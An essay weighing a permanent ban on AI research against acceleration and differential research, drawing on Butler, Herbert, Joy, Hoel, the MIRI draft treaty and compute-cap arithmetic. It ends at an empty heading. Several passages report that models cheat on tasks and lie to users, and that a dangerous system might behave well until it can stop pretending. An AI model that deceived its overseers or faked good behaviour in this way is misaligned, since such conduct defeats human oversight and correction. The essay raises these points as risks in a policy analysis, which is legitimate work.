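# Banning AI research compared with acceleration and differential research

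## What a Butlerian ban would forbid

A Butlerian ban is a prohibition on research into artificial intelligence (AI) as such. It would cover study and publication as well as building, with no end date. The name comes from the Butlerian Jihad, a war in the backstory of Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, after which humanity outlaws thinking machines. People who want such a ban fear that advanced AI will destroy humanity or displace it. Critics answer that a ban would stop the wrong researchers and prevent worthwhile benefits. A pause is a milder measure that would temporarily stop some AI development, with stated conditions or a date for resuming.

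The ban competes with two other policies, accelerationism and differential research. Accelerationism is the view that developers should build AI as fast as they can, because its benefits, or the dangers of waiting, outweigh its risks. Differential research means advancing protective knowledge and technology relative to dangerous ones, so that the protection arrives first. In AI, it favours safety research over capability research. Safety research makes AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, or shows how likely they are to cause it. Capability research makes systems able to do more, or to do the same with less computation.

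The choice became practical in 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for the industry to coordinate its speed. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic's rival OpenAI had paused training of its latest models by 25 September, and that four days later President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

### Butler's letter and Herbert's commandment

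In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who admired Darwin. Butler proposed treating machines as a new kingdom of life, with the lever as its first ancestor. He reasoned that people choose which machines to keep and improve, so human choice does for machines what natural selection does for animals, but faster. People also keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and he expected this power to eventually serve machines as intellect serves humans. Humans would then be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans.

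Butler expected the machines to treat people without cruelty, as people treat cattle, because they would need people to repair them and build their successors. He thought humanity would probably be better off than before. He still called for "war to the death" and urged his readers to destroy every machine of every sort, mainly because he objected to humanity losing its supremacy. He argued that if destroying the machines was impossible, that proved humanity's servitude had already begun.

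In *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about an imaginary country, Butler turned the war into a law. Some four hundred years before the narrator arrives, a professor writes a book arguing that machines will supplant the human race, and he convinces the country. The Erewhonians destroy every machine that has not been in use for more than 271 years, a figure they reach by haggling, and they forbid all further improvements and inventions. The ban on inventions makes *Erewhon* the ancestor of a research ban, because it covers machines that nobody has thought of yet. Real bans also need a line between permitted and forbidden machines, and the Erewhonian cutoff shows how arbitrary that line can be, since the professor's argument gives no reason to choose 271 years over 270.

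In a letter to Charles Darwin of 11 May 1872, Butler called the theory "obviously absurd" and said he had developed it "for mere fun", to show how easily a little ingenuity can make an absurd proposition plausible. This doesn't show whether the argument is sound, but it means Butler can't be counted as an early advocate.

Readers commonly take the name of Herbert's Jihad as a nod to Butler. *Dune notes*, an annotated collection of passages from the novels, reproduces Herbert's glossary entry, which describes a 93-year crusade against "computers, thinking machines, and conscious robots" and gives its chief commandment as "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind." In the first novel, the grievance is over how people used the machines, rather than a machine rebellion. A character tells the young hero that people had once handed their thinking over to machines in the hope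 of becoming free, but that this only permitted "other men with machines to enslave them".

Popular Science's *'Dune' tried to warn us against AI* accordingly describes the war as a revolt against a ruling class of technocrats. This reading fits a 1968 newspaper article by Herbert, quoted in O'Reilly's book *Frank Herbert*. In it, Herbert imagined a violent revolt at the turn of the century, after years in which computer records had been used to harass people who disagreed with the majority. The machine tyrant Omnius comes from prequels by Brian Herbert and Kevin J. Anderson, who expanded on an event that the original novels mention only in passing, according to SlashFilm's *What Happened To The Thinking Machines In The Dune Universe*.

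A ban helps against AI that acts against everyone to the degree that it slows AI development. But if the danger is people with machines ruling people without them, a ban that most countries obey and a few ignore could create the situation that Herbert's rebels fought against.

### Relinquishment and the first call for a jihad

The computer scientist Bill Joy made a serious proposal based on similar fears. His *Wired* essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (Joy, 2000) discusses genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics together, including intelligent robots, which he thought possible by 2030. Self-replication alarmed him most, because a robot or engineered organism that copies itself can spread after its maker has lost control of it. He also thought individuals and small groups could cause such damage, because they would need only knowledge, not large facilities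 or rare raw materials.

Joy rejected colonising space as a solution because it would leave most people behind and the danger might follow the colonists. He also rejected defensive shields. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed a kind of nanotechnological immune system for the biosphere, but Joy objected that it might malfunction and attack the biosphere itself. The remaining option was what he called relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

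The weakest step in Joy's argument is his rejection of shields, which amounts to rejecting differential research. He argued against shields in missile defence and nanotechnology, then extended the conclusion to robotics and genetics with little more than an assertion that similar difficulties apply. Vaccines look like an exception, because they shield people against pathogens and their side effects are far less harmful than the diseases.

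Joy cited as precedent the United States' unilateral decision to stop developing biological weapons and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. He conceded that his own proposal would require a similar verification system on an unprecedented scale, with some loss of privacy. His proposal also goes further than the convention, which outlaws a class of weapons but leaves microbiology lawful. The limit on knowledge drew the angriest response. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, a founder of the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation, grouped Joy with the "theocrats, autocrats, and technocrats" who had attacked the free pursuit of knowledge for centuries.

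Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and novelist, used Herbert's name for the idea in "We need a Butlerian Jihad against AI", published on 30 June 2021. In the subtitle, he proposed banning AI research "by treating it like human-animal hybrids". His argument depends on this comparison. Most people would object to making such hybrids whatever their uses, and Hoel wanted people to react the same way to strong AI, meaning AI with general abilities like a human's, as opposed to weak AI, which does particular tasks.

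Hoel's title is broader than his proposal. *A Proposal to ban AI research as "A Sound of Thunder"*, a science-fiction writer's reply to Hoel from the same year, quotes his proposed rule, under which a company would have to show that its AI fails certain general tests, is specialised in some fundamental way, and is "absolutely not conscious in the way humans are". Hoel wrote in exchanges with readers of his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, that nothing would stop weak AI. He thought strong AI could be stopped, because only the very large technology companies would have the computing power and expertise to train it, and governments can regulate a few large companies.

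The reply identified three faults in the rule. First, the forbidden abilities may be hard to separate from the useful ones. Second, a system must be built before anyone can find out whether it passes a forbidden test, and if it passes, somebody must decide whether to destroy it. Third, a machine might have a kind of consciousness so unlike the human kind that no test would detect it. The reply concluded that the only sure rule would be a ban on all AI research, and put the chance of that near zero. One of Hoel's readers raised a related objection that work on driverless cars and language models supplies the parts of strong AI, so a rule that permits such work may not hold back strong AI for long.

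These objections seriously weaken the test for consciousness. They weaken the demand that systems be specialised less, because an inspector can check that at least roughly from what a company trains a system to do. Hoel later put less weight on whether the machine is conscious. In *How to Prevent the Coming Inhuman Future*, he argued that intelligence and consciousness can exist separately, and that highly intelligent machines with no inner experience would also be "abominations" that people should work to prevent. Taking the two essays together, a strong AI is unacceptable whether it is conscious in the human way or not conscious at all.

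Compact's *We Must Declare Jihad Against A.I* carried the slogan further, urging policymakers to go beyond a moratorium to "a broader indefinite AI ban". In Blaze Media's *Against the Butlerian Jihad!*, the writer rejects the role of jihadist that some of his readers had assigned to him, and lists air strikes on data centres among the "jihad-like options" that have gained influence.

### A ladder of restrictions

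"Banning AI" can mean very different things. The restrictions below run from the narrowest to the widest.

1. Deployment. A government forbids a use and leaves the underlying technology alone. AI Now Institute's *Will a New Regulation on AI Help Tame the Machine*, which dates from before the European Union passed its AI Act, gives the example of biometric surveillance in public spaces, which the Act was to make illegal.
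2. Training. Developers may not create new large systems, though they may go on selling and studying the ones they have. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 asked laboratories for a halt of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.
3. Publication. Researchers may work but may not share their methods. Joy recalled that governments could confine military nuclear research to national laboratories such as Los Alamos and keep the results secret for as long as possible.
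4. Research. Nobody may look for better methods at all. This is the law of *Erewhon*, and Joy's relinquishment would impose it on selected fields.
5. Discussion and thought. The very idea becomes taboo. In a later *Dune* novel the emperor Leto explains that the Jihad had aimed at "a machine-attitude as much as the machines". Not even the Erewhonians go so far, for they keep their old machines in a museum and readily tell a foreigner why their ancestors stopped making them. Joy, for his part, wanted much more public discussion.

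A Butlerian ban permanently forbids AI research, along with publication and training. A permanent law against using face recognition in the street is not a Butlerian ban, because engineers may still improve face recognition. Hoel's rule is not one either, because it would leave research on specialised systems lawful. The proposed treaty against superintelligence (AI that far surpasses humans in nearly all intellectual work) also falls short, because it targets only one kind of system.

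A pause can apply at any level, because a rule's scope is separate from its duration. The 2023 letter called for a pause on training. Boston University's *It's Time to Push Pause on Artificial Intelligence, Says BU Philosopher*, an interview with Juliet Floyd, discusses a moratorium on research.

Some proposals fall between a pause and a ban. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, commented under Hoel's essay at The Intrinsic Perspective that the benefits of AI would still be there in a hundred or a thousand years, and suggested pausing all AI research, "not forever, just for a few centuries". This is by definition a pause, because he would let research resume given confidence that AI will treat our descendants well. In practice it raises the problems of a ban, since nobody now alive would see it end and governments would have to enforce it for longer than most states have existed.

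### Two senses of "counterproductive"

Critics who call the ban counterproductive mean one of two things. They may mean that it would backfire by raising the risk of an AI catastrophe, or that it would lower that risk but still do more harm than good. Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe without the ban, *q* the probability with it, *L* the loss in a catastrophe, and *C* everything else lost because of the ban, such as medical advances that never come. The ban backfires if *q* is greater than *p*, and it does more harm than good if *C* is greater than (*p* − *q*) × *L*. A ban that backfires also does more harm than good, unless it brings some separate benefit large enough to make up for the added risk.

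*A Proposal to ban AI research* argues that a moratorium would backfire because some countries would refuse to sign it and North Korea would treat it as a chance to get ahead of its enemies, so strong AI would come from the worst possible makers. This argument depends on whether such a state could build strong AI on its own, which Hoel's point about computing power gives some reason to doubt. The paper also argues that a ban would lose the benefits of driverless cars. Road accidents killed about 1.35 million people in 2016, and if AI drivers prevented a tenth of such deaths, they would save 135,000 lives a year.

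A small reduction in the risk of extinction would offset even this large number of deaths. With eight billion people alive, a ban that lowered the probability of extinction by 1 in 59,000 for each year it lasted would save as many lives, on average, as were lost on the roads because of it. This calculation leaves out every other benefit of AI, so it does not show that a ban is justified. It does show that the objection that a ban would do too much harm depends on how much the ban would reduce the risk, which the reply never estimates. The road deaths also don't count against Hoel's own rule, which would keep driverless cars legal.

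Hoel could dismiss the question of what a ban would forgo, because he holds that strong AI is wrong in itself, and people who think an act is wrong in itself do not usually ask what they give up by abstaining. He cannot so easily dismiss the risk that a ban would backfire, because if a ban in law-abiding countries leads to strong AI being built elsewhere, the thing he considers an abomination will exist anyway.

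## The case for banning AI research

Hoel wants a ban because he thinks strong AI is wrong in itself, whereas Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want one because they think superintelligence would kill everyone. Both are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and in 2025 they published a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Why a research ban?*, on the book's companion website, they explain why governments should restrict research as well as hardware. Their argument, including the book's main claim, runs as follows.

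1. Superintelligence that anyone builds with present methods, or anything like them, will kill everyone.
2. Nobody knows how many breakthroughs remain before AI systems can do AI research and build smarter systems. It could be one or five.
3. Governments can keep people from building superintelligence by controlling hardware, but only while the work takes large numbers of specialised chips.
4. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips that the work takes.
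5. Controls on hardware will therefore fail in time unless research into better algorithms stops or slows greatly.
6. A law against that research would slow it greatly.

They conclude that governments should make the research illegal.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four of their MIRI colleagues (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), briefly defends the claim about extinction. It argues that developers cannot reliably control an AI system's goals, because training produces the system's behaviour by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers, rather than engineers writing it line by line. Nobody can reliably tell from those numbers what goal the system has, or set them to give it a chosen goal. Developers already struggle with easier tasks, such as stopping users from tricking models into producing forbidden output and stopping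 models from cheating on tasks or lying to users. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might kill people deliberately, to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. When a weaker system fails, developers can correct it and try again, but they would not survive a failure of this kind.

In 2017 a single paper described the transformer, an algorithm that made it practical to train useful AI on specialised commercial chips, and the wave of large language models followed. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that another such paper could let people train powerful AI on consumer hardware. Preventing superintelligence would then require much more intrusive measures, which would also fail sooner. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a related danger, in which AI systems become able to improve AI software without needing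 more chips. Each improvement may then help them make the next one, and limits on hardware would no longer hold them back.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no law can stop scientists from thinking about efficient algorithms in private, and that some might share results through an underground network. They guess that a law against publishing new algorithms would still deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people" and nearly all companies, leaving police and intelligence agencies to deal with the rest.

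They offer no data for the one-in-a-thousand figure, and the number of people it represents depends on who counts as a potential researcher. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, so one in a thousand would be 5 or 70 people. But Scher and colleagues also think millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, and one in a thousand of ten million people is 10,000. The argument still holds if some people break the law, because it requires only that research slow greatly.

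### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues turn the argument into a draft treaty, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence. It restricts four kinds of research:

- better methods of training general-purpose AI, if they would bring it significantly closer to superintelligence or sharply cut the computation it takes
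- methods of training AI across many unmonitored sites, or of evading the treaty's limits in other ways
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international technical body would class each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Controlled research could continue under monitoring. Governments would have to stop prohibited research and could not fund, host, teach or publish it. The restrictions could extend beyond today's machine learning to any approach that seems likely to lead to superintelligence, such as AI modelled on the brain.

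Under the draft, research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, stays legal so long as it does not advance general abilities. People could also keep using existing AI models. The restrictions could last for decades, but the coalition could lift them once researchers had, for example, years of success in making AI systems safe.

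The treaty would limit training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. It would forbid new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10^23. Developers would need approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. The technical body could make exceptions, such as for driverless cars and medicine.

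DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the proposed cap. Scher and colleagues set the cap this low because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would take.

They see three risks in letting research continue. The first is steady progress, which they estimate cuts the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. The second is a sudden jump. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress, and they warn that the next such jump might come with little notice. The third is that a different approach to AI succeeds with far less computation, so a cap designed for today's methods would not prevent it.

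The authors call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" and write that they "are not excited about the prospect". They hope the restriction would do negligible damage outside AI, but accept that it must be fairly broad within the field.

A ban on AI research may have to be broader than its supporters hope. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, presented the design mainly as a better way to translate between languages. An official reading it then could easily have classed it as work on a particular application and permitted it. To stop the next advance of this kind, officials would have to restrict a good deal of work that looks just as specialised.

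### How fast a training cap wears out

The case for restricting AI research as well as training depends heavily on algorithmic efficiency, which is how much AI capability a given amount of computation yields. If a dangerous system would take *M* times as much computation as the law allows, and efficiency grows by a factor of *g* every year, the safety margin lasts log *M* / log *g* years.

The table applies this formula to a hundredfold margin and to a second limit in the draft agreement, which would let people keep up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. As efficiency grows, fewer chips can do the same work, and the last column gives the time until one chip can do what 16 do now.

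| Yearly growth in efficiency | Hundredfold margin gone after | One chip does the work of 16 after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.6 years | 4.0 years |
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |
| 10 times | 2.0 years | 1.2 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 0.7 years |

The hundredfold margin is an assumption, but a gain of that size would matter to the agreement because its ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is a hundred times the level at which monitoring starts. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips can perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week. After a hundredfold gain in efficiency, someone with those chips could, in about a week and without telling anyone, match the largest run that the treaty allows today. The coalition could keep lowering its limits, but it would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and think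 would be wrong.

The growth rate of efficiency is very uncertain. The threefold rate comes from a 2024 paper that covers only pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three sources that put the rate at roughly three to four times a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of ability. Their estimate of the growth rate was higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. A sixfold rate, double the older figure, would be consistent with that finding.

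The sixtyfold rate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the team behind the draft agreement. The analysis tracks how the least computation used to reach each level of ability fell among models from 2023 to 2025. An average weighted by the author's judgement gives 60 times a year, while the median gives 16. The author forecast a lower rate for the following year, about 20 times, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

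*The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports that estimates of yearly gains in training efficiency range from about 1.1 to 300 times once uncertainty is included. A hundredfold margin would last 48 years at the lowest rate and under ten months at the highest. The range is wide mainly because companies often do not reveal how much computation they use and models soon outgrow the tests. The post's own guess is 10 times a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50, and it suggests that much of the gain may come from better training data. If so, a ban on new algorithms that left data alone would miss a large part of the problem. The draft agreement would cover this part, because it counts the selection and generation of data as training methods.

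A more serious objection to the efficiency argument comes from *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a paper from the MIT laboratory FutureTech. It finds that most of the gain depends on scale, so algorithms have improved far less for small models than for large ones. In one example from the study, cited by Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP, but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds, the growth rates that researchers measure in large models overstate how soon a small, hidden cluster becomes dangerous. However, the study does not settle the matter, because it extrapolates from experiments of at most 10^18 FLOP to models of 10^23.

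A cap on training might also slow research, even if the law still allowed that research. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a team at the University of Chicago found that the largest advances in algorithms needed large amounts of computation to develop and test. Researchers who could not run large experiments would presumably make fewer such advances.

These findings weaken the claim that a cap is useless without a research ban, but having both still has an advantage. If a ban slowed progress to a tenth of its speed, a margin that would have lasted 4.2 years would last 42, and one that would have lasted 1.1 years would last 11. The case for a ban therefore holds even if some research continues, but it depends heavily on how well the law deters people.

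### Aguirre's narrower limits

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants to prevent superintelligence without banning research. He objects to AI that combines great autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system with only one or two of these properties can remain what he calls Tool AI, which he wants people to develop for medicine, science and education.

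He proposes four measures. Governments would track the computation used for AI and set hard caps on how much developers may use to train and run a system. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would face strict liability, so they would pay for any harm even if they had taken care. Regulation would grow stricter with the level of risk. None of these measures bans research into better algorithms, and most AI would stay legal.

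Aguirre's caps, like the cap in the draft agreement, would become less effective as algorithms grew more efficient, so governments would have to keep lowering them. His liability rule avoids this problem because it depends on what a system can do, not on how much computation went into it. But the rule works by making developers afraid of paying damages. That could restrain a company that fears accidents of an ordinary size. It does little to prevent extinction, after which nobody could sue, or to restrain a developer whom no court can reach.

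The choice between Aguirre's plan and the MIRI plan therefore depends largely on how long the limits must last. If governments need only a few years, periodically lowering the caps may be enough. If they need decades, even the threefold rate would make a fixed cap ineffective long before that time was up.

### Stigma and unemployment

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist. Some supporters of a ban hope that moral stigma could create it, or even substitute for a law. Hoel's comparison with human-animal hybrids appeals to the same kind of feeling. If most people came to see AI research as shameful, students would choose other subjects and investors would invest elsewhere. Suppliers might refuse to deal with AI companies, and legislators would find a ban easier to pass. AI researchers may be especially sensitive to such pressure, because they are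 used to prestige and can easily find other well-paid work.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely partly on this effect, writing on *If Anyone Builds It* that they expect research to slow more if people widely understand that it could kill everyone. Scher and colleagues likewise think most researchers want to be law-abiding and employed, so pushing dangerous work outside accepted norms would have a large effect.

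AI research is hard to stigmatize because "AI" covers so many things. People who are disgusted by one use of AI may blame the company responsible and continue to rely on AI for medical scans or translation. A stigma strong enough to cover the whole field would probably also fall on researchers who work on safety or on the applications that the draft agreement encourages.

Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, look for support for a ban among workers. Their paper, in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, replies to the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who had suggested letting AI accidents happen and using them to win support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a campaign. They also doubt that it would work, because companies can present a small accident as a fault they can fix,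 and after a large one it may be too late. There may also be no warning, because a dangerous system could behave well until it was powerful enough to stop pretending.

Sterri and Skjelbred propose using job losses to build support for a ban on advanced AI research. If AI replaced workers quickly and in many countries at once, unions and small businesses might unite behind a ban. The losses would have to come as a shock, because in a slow transition workers may find new jobs or blame themselves for not retraining. They accept the uncomfortable implication that people who want a ban might, for now, support faster automation and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as a universal basic income.

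They defend this as less objectionable than exploiting accidents, since people generally allow employers to replace workers with machines. But they call the strategy "ethically dubious" and acknowledge that mass unemployment could itself add to the danger by leaving more skilled people willing to misuse AI, bringing authoritarian governments to power, or raising the risk of war. Another objection is that dangerous systems may arrive before the job losses. They reply that AI companies need profitable products to keep their investors, so automation will probably come first.

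Secrecy is another problem. The plan needs some campaigners to speed up automation while others organise the people it harms, and a published paper questions whether it could survive becoming public.

The coalition's aims would also differ from those of people who fear extinction. A drivers' union has good reason to oppose driverless lorries, which the draft agreement would allow, but little reason to oppose a more efficient training algorithm that poses no immediate threat to jobs. Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge that such a movement might stigmatise or ban AI safety research, though they hope it would learn to distinguish this from capability research.

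### The near-certainty of disaster

The case for a ban rests mainly on the premise that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares make this claim about any superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques". Few experts think extinction is that likely. Scher and colleagues report that many put the risk of extinction from AI at around 10 percent. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale disaster at 10 to 25 percent.

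Scher and colleagues respond that a 10 percent risk is already unacceptable, and that governments strictly regulate nuclear power for risks hundreds of times less likely. This is a good argument for strong measures of some kind, but a weaker one for a ban, because a ban's harms are more likely to outweigh its benefits when the risk is lower.

Suppose a ban on AI research has a 30 percent chance of working, and that it eliminates the risk of extinction if it works but doubles the risk if it fails, because less careful developers take over. If the risk without a ban is 10 percent, the ban raises it to 14 percent. If the risk without a ban is 95 percent, the ban lowers it to at most 70 percent, because the risk after a failed ban cannot exceed 100 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why people who agree that AI could cause extinction can disagree about a ban, which has little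 downside for those who think extinction is nearly certain without one.

Critics reject the claim that disaster is nearly certain, partly because it concerns present techniques and understanding, which may improve before anyone builds a superintelligence. Some AI companies hope to speed up that improvement by having early AI systems do safety research. Scher and colleagues answer that those systems might be unable to solve the problem, or might themselves have the wrong goals. They call the plan an irresponsible gamble, but say it might work if companies were much more cautious than they are now. That concession is hard to reconcile with near-certain disaster unless one is also nearly certain that the companies will stay careless.

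Other critics expect society to adapt by building defences, as it has with most dangerous technologies. Scher and colleagues reply that attack may take far fewer resources than defence in some fields, and give biological weapons as a possible example. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have the advantage for a time. These are reasons to expect serious harm, but concluding that everyone would die requires a further argument.

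The deepest disagreement is over whether developers can learn from weaker systems how to make stronger ones safe. Sterri and Skjelbred, who favour a ban, grant that preventing minor accidents can teach people how to prevent catastrophic ones. Yudkowsky, Soares and their allies expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that nobody could recover from a failure. The behaviour of today's models cannot settle whether they are right. A model might behave well only until it no longer has to, and when one behaves badly, developers can still study the failure and correct it. The evidence is compatible with a substantial risk of extinction, but it does not justify near-certainty that extinction will happen.

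## The case for speeding AI up

Accelerationists give different reasons for speeding AI up. The investor Marc Andreessen trusts markets more than planners. The founders of Mechanize, a company founded to automate the whole economy, think people will build powerful AI whatever anyone decides. Others want to beat a rival state, usually China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, built a model in which faster growth makes extinction less likely. Someone can reject one of these arguments and still accept another, so each needs a separate answer.

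### Markets against planners

Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023) sets out his thoughts on the benefits of technology and free markets, as Hagy reported in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ says the myth of Frankenstein* (2023). The essay draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that knowledge of what people want and can do is scattered among millions of them. No planner can collect that knowledge, but prices respond to it. A government that slows AI down therefore cannot know what it is giving up, and Andreessen holds it responsible for the deaths that AI would have prevented. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), he and his business partner also discussed how technology can support marginalised communities.

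Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that the physicist Guillaume Verdon helped to start in 2022 under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. Besides the economic argument, its founders claimed that physics favours forms of life and intelligence that capture more energy, and that people should help this process along. But a tendency in nature doesn't create a duty to further it. The universe's tendency towards disorder, for example, doesn't mean that people ought to increase disorder.

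Hayek's point is a good reason to doubt that officials could choose which AI products people need, but it gives little reason to think that markets will price the risk of extinction, because most of that risk falls on people who are neither buyers nor sellers. Economists call this an externality, and even supporters of free markets commonly accept taxes, liability rules or regulation as remedies. Companies in a market also learn by trial and error. When one makes a bad bet and goes bankrupt, others can learn from it, but nobody can learn from an error that kills everyone. Andreessen's argument is therefore strong for driverless cars and drug discovery, where people can recover from mistakes, but weak for superintelligence.

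### If someone will build it anyway

In 2025 the founders of Mechanize, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, published a post called "The future of AI is already written". In a passage that Drago quotes in *Technocalvinism*, they discuss the apparent choice between building agents that automate entire jobs and building tools that only assist workers, a choice they think is an illusion. *Human agency at stake* summarizes their position as the view that people discover the tree of possible technologies rather than creating it, and that they do not control their path through it.

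The best evidence for this view is that separate societies have often invented the same things. The peoples of ancient Mexico, for example, developed writing without contact with Mesopotamia, but some two thousand years later. Even if a technology will eventually arrive, we can infer little from this about when. *Human agency at stake* also objects that a few events have an outsized effect on history, so outcomes can diverge. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that prominent debates about the future of AI are largely philosophical disagreements about technological change. If that is right, new facts may not settle whether Mechanize's founders are correct.

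Even if they are correct, it doesn't follow that anyone should hurry. Haste, like a ban, must do more good than harm, so a developer must gain more than *D* × *L* from it, where *D* is the amount by which haste raises the total probability of catastrophe and *L* is again the loss in one. *D* can be above zero even if AI is certain to arrive, because the danger also depends on when it arrives and how carefully people build it. People who say "it will happen anyway" overlook this and treat *D* as zero. One developer's haste may lead its rivals to cut their testing short, and it may make AI arrive sooner, which leaves less time for safety research. If haste adds one percentage point to the probability of extinction, the expected loss is 80 million of the eight billion people alive.

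The inevitability of AI is a reason for a developer to hurry only if its speed affects neither how fast other developers move nor the total risk. This may be true of a small company whose work nobody copies. But such a company cannot claim to bring the benefits of AI any sooner, so all it gains by hurrying is a larger share of the profits. A company that does claim to bring the benefits forward has admitted that its speed matters, and must also count the risks it brings forward. A developer might instead argue that it is more careful than the rivals it would overtake. That could be a good reason to hurry, but it depends on how careful the developer is, which outsiders can examine, and not on whether AI is inevitable.

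An inevitable future may still be a bad one. *Water Above the Ocean* also accepts that technology largely determines the course of history, and presents AI as worrying for that reason. Governments that no longer need their citizens' labour would have less incentive to treat them well.

### Racing a rival state

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do it safely. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

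Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) attacks the statement, arguing that if the West banned the research, China would carry on and gain a monopoly on superintelligence, and rogue states or criminals might build it in secret. The West would then lack a good superintelligence, which the article considers the only protection against a bad one. The article also argues that a ban will never happen, because companies, investors and armed forces all want the technology and because the laboratories ignored the 2023 call for a six-month pause.

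This is an argument against a ban that binds only the West. The statement is not limited to the West, and the MIRI treaty would have the United States and China lead the coalition together. The writer's opposition also doesn't depend on China, because he believes that humanity has a cosmic duty to create "superintelligent mind children" and says that this alone would oblige him to oppose any ban.

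A stronger version of the argument would concede that racing is dangerous but claim that losing is worse. Suppose, for illustration, that a country that holds back has a 40 percent chance of building superintelligence before its rival, and that whoever builds it has a 10 percent chance of losing control and killing everyone. If the country races, its chance of being first rises to 70 percent, but the chance that the winner loses control rises to 20 percent. Count being first and keeping control as 1, extinction as 0, and living under the rival's superintelligence as *s*. Holding back is then worth 0.9 × (0.4 + 0.6*s*) and racing is worth 0.8 × (0.7 + 0.3*s*), so racing is better only if *s* is less than two-thirds.

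So a government has reason to race if it regards a rival's victory as nearly as bad as extinction, but not if it regards it as merely unpleasant. This calculation assumes that the rival does not react. If the rival also speeds up and the country's chance of being first falls back to 40 percent, the danger has doubled with no gain to either side, and racing is worse for any *s* above zero. The case for racing is therefore strongest when a rival cannot keep up or will not agree to a verifiable limit.

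Max Tegmark and Dean Ball also argued about China in Doom Debates' *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025), where Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, defended a prohibition. Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, had helped to write America's AI Action Plan as a White House adviser. They also debated liability and whether AI needs a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a drug before a company can sell it. Ball had earlier objected that the statement was too vague to turn into policy. He has a point, since the signatories do not say whose agreement would make a consensus or how anyone would measure public support. But a prohibition need not be vague, and the MIRI draft, published a month after the statement, is far more specific.

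### Washington and Meta in 2026

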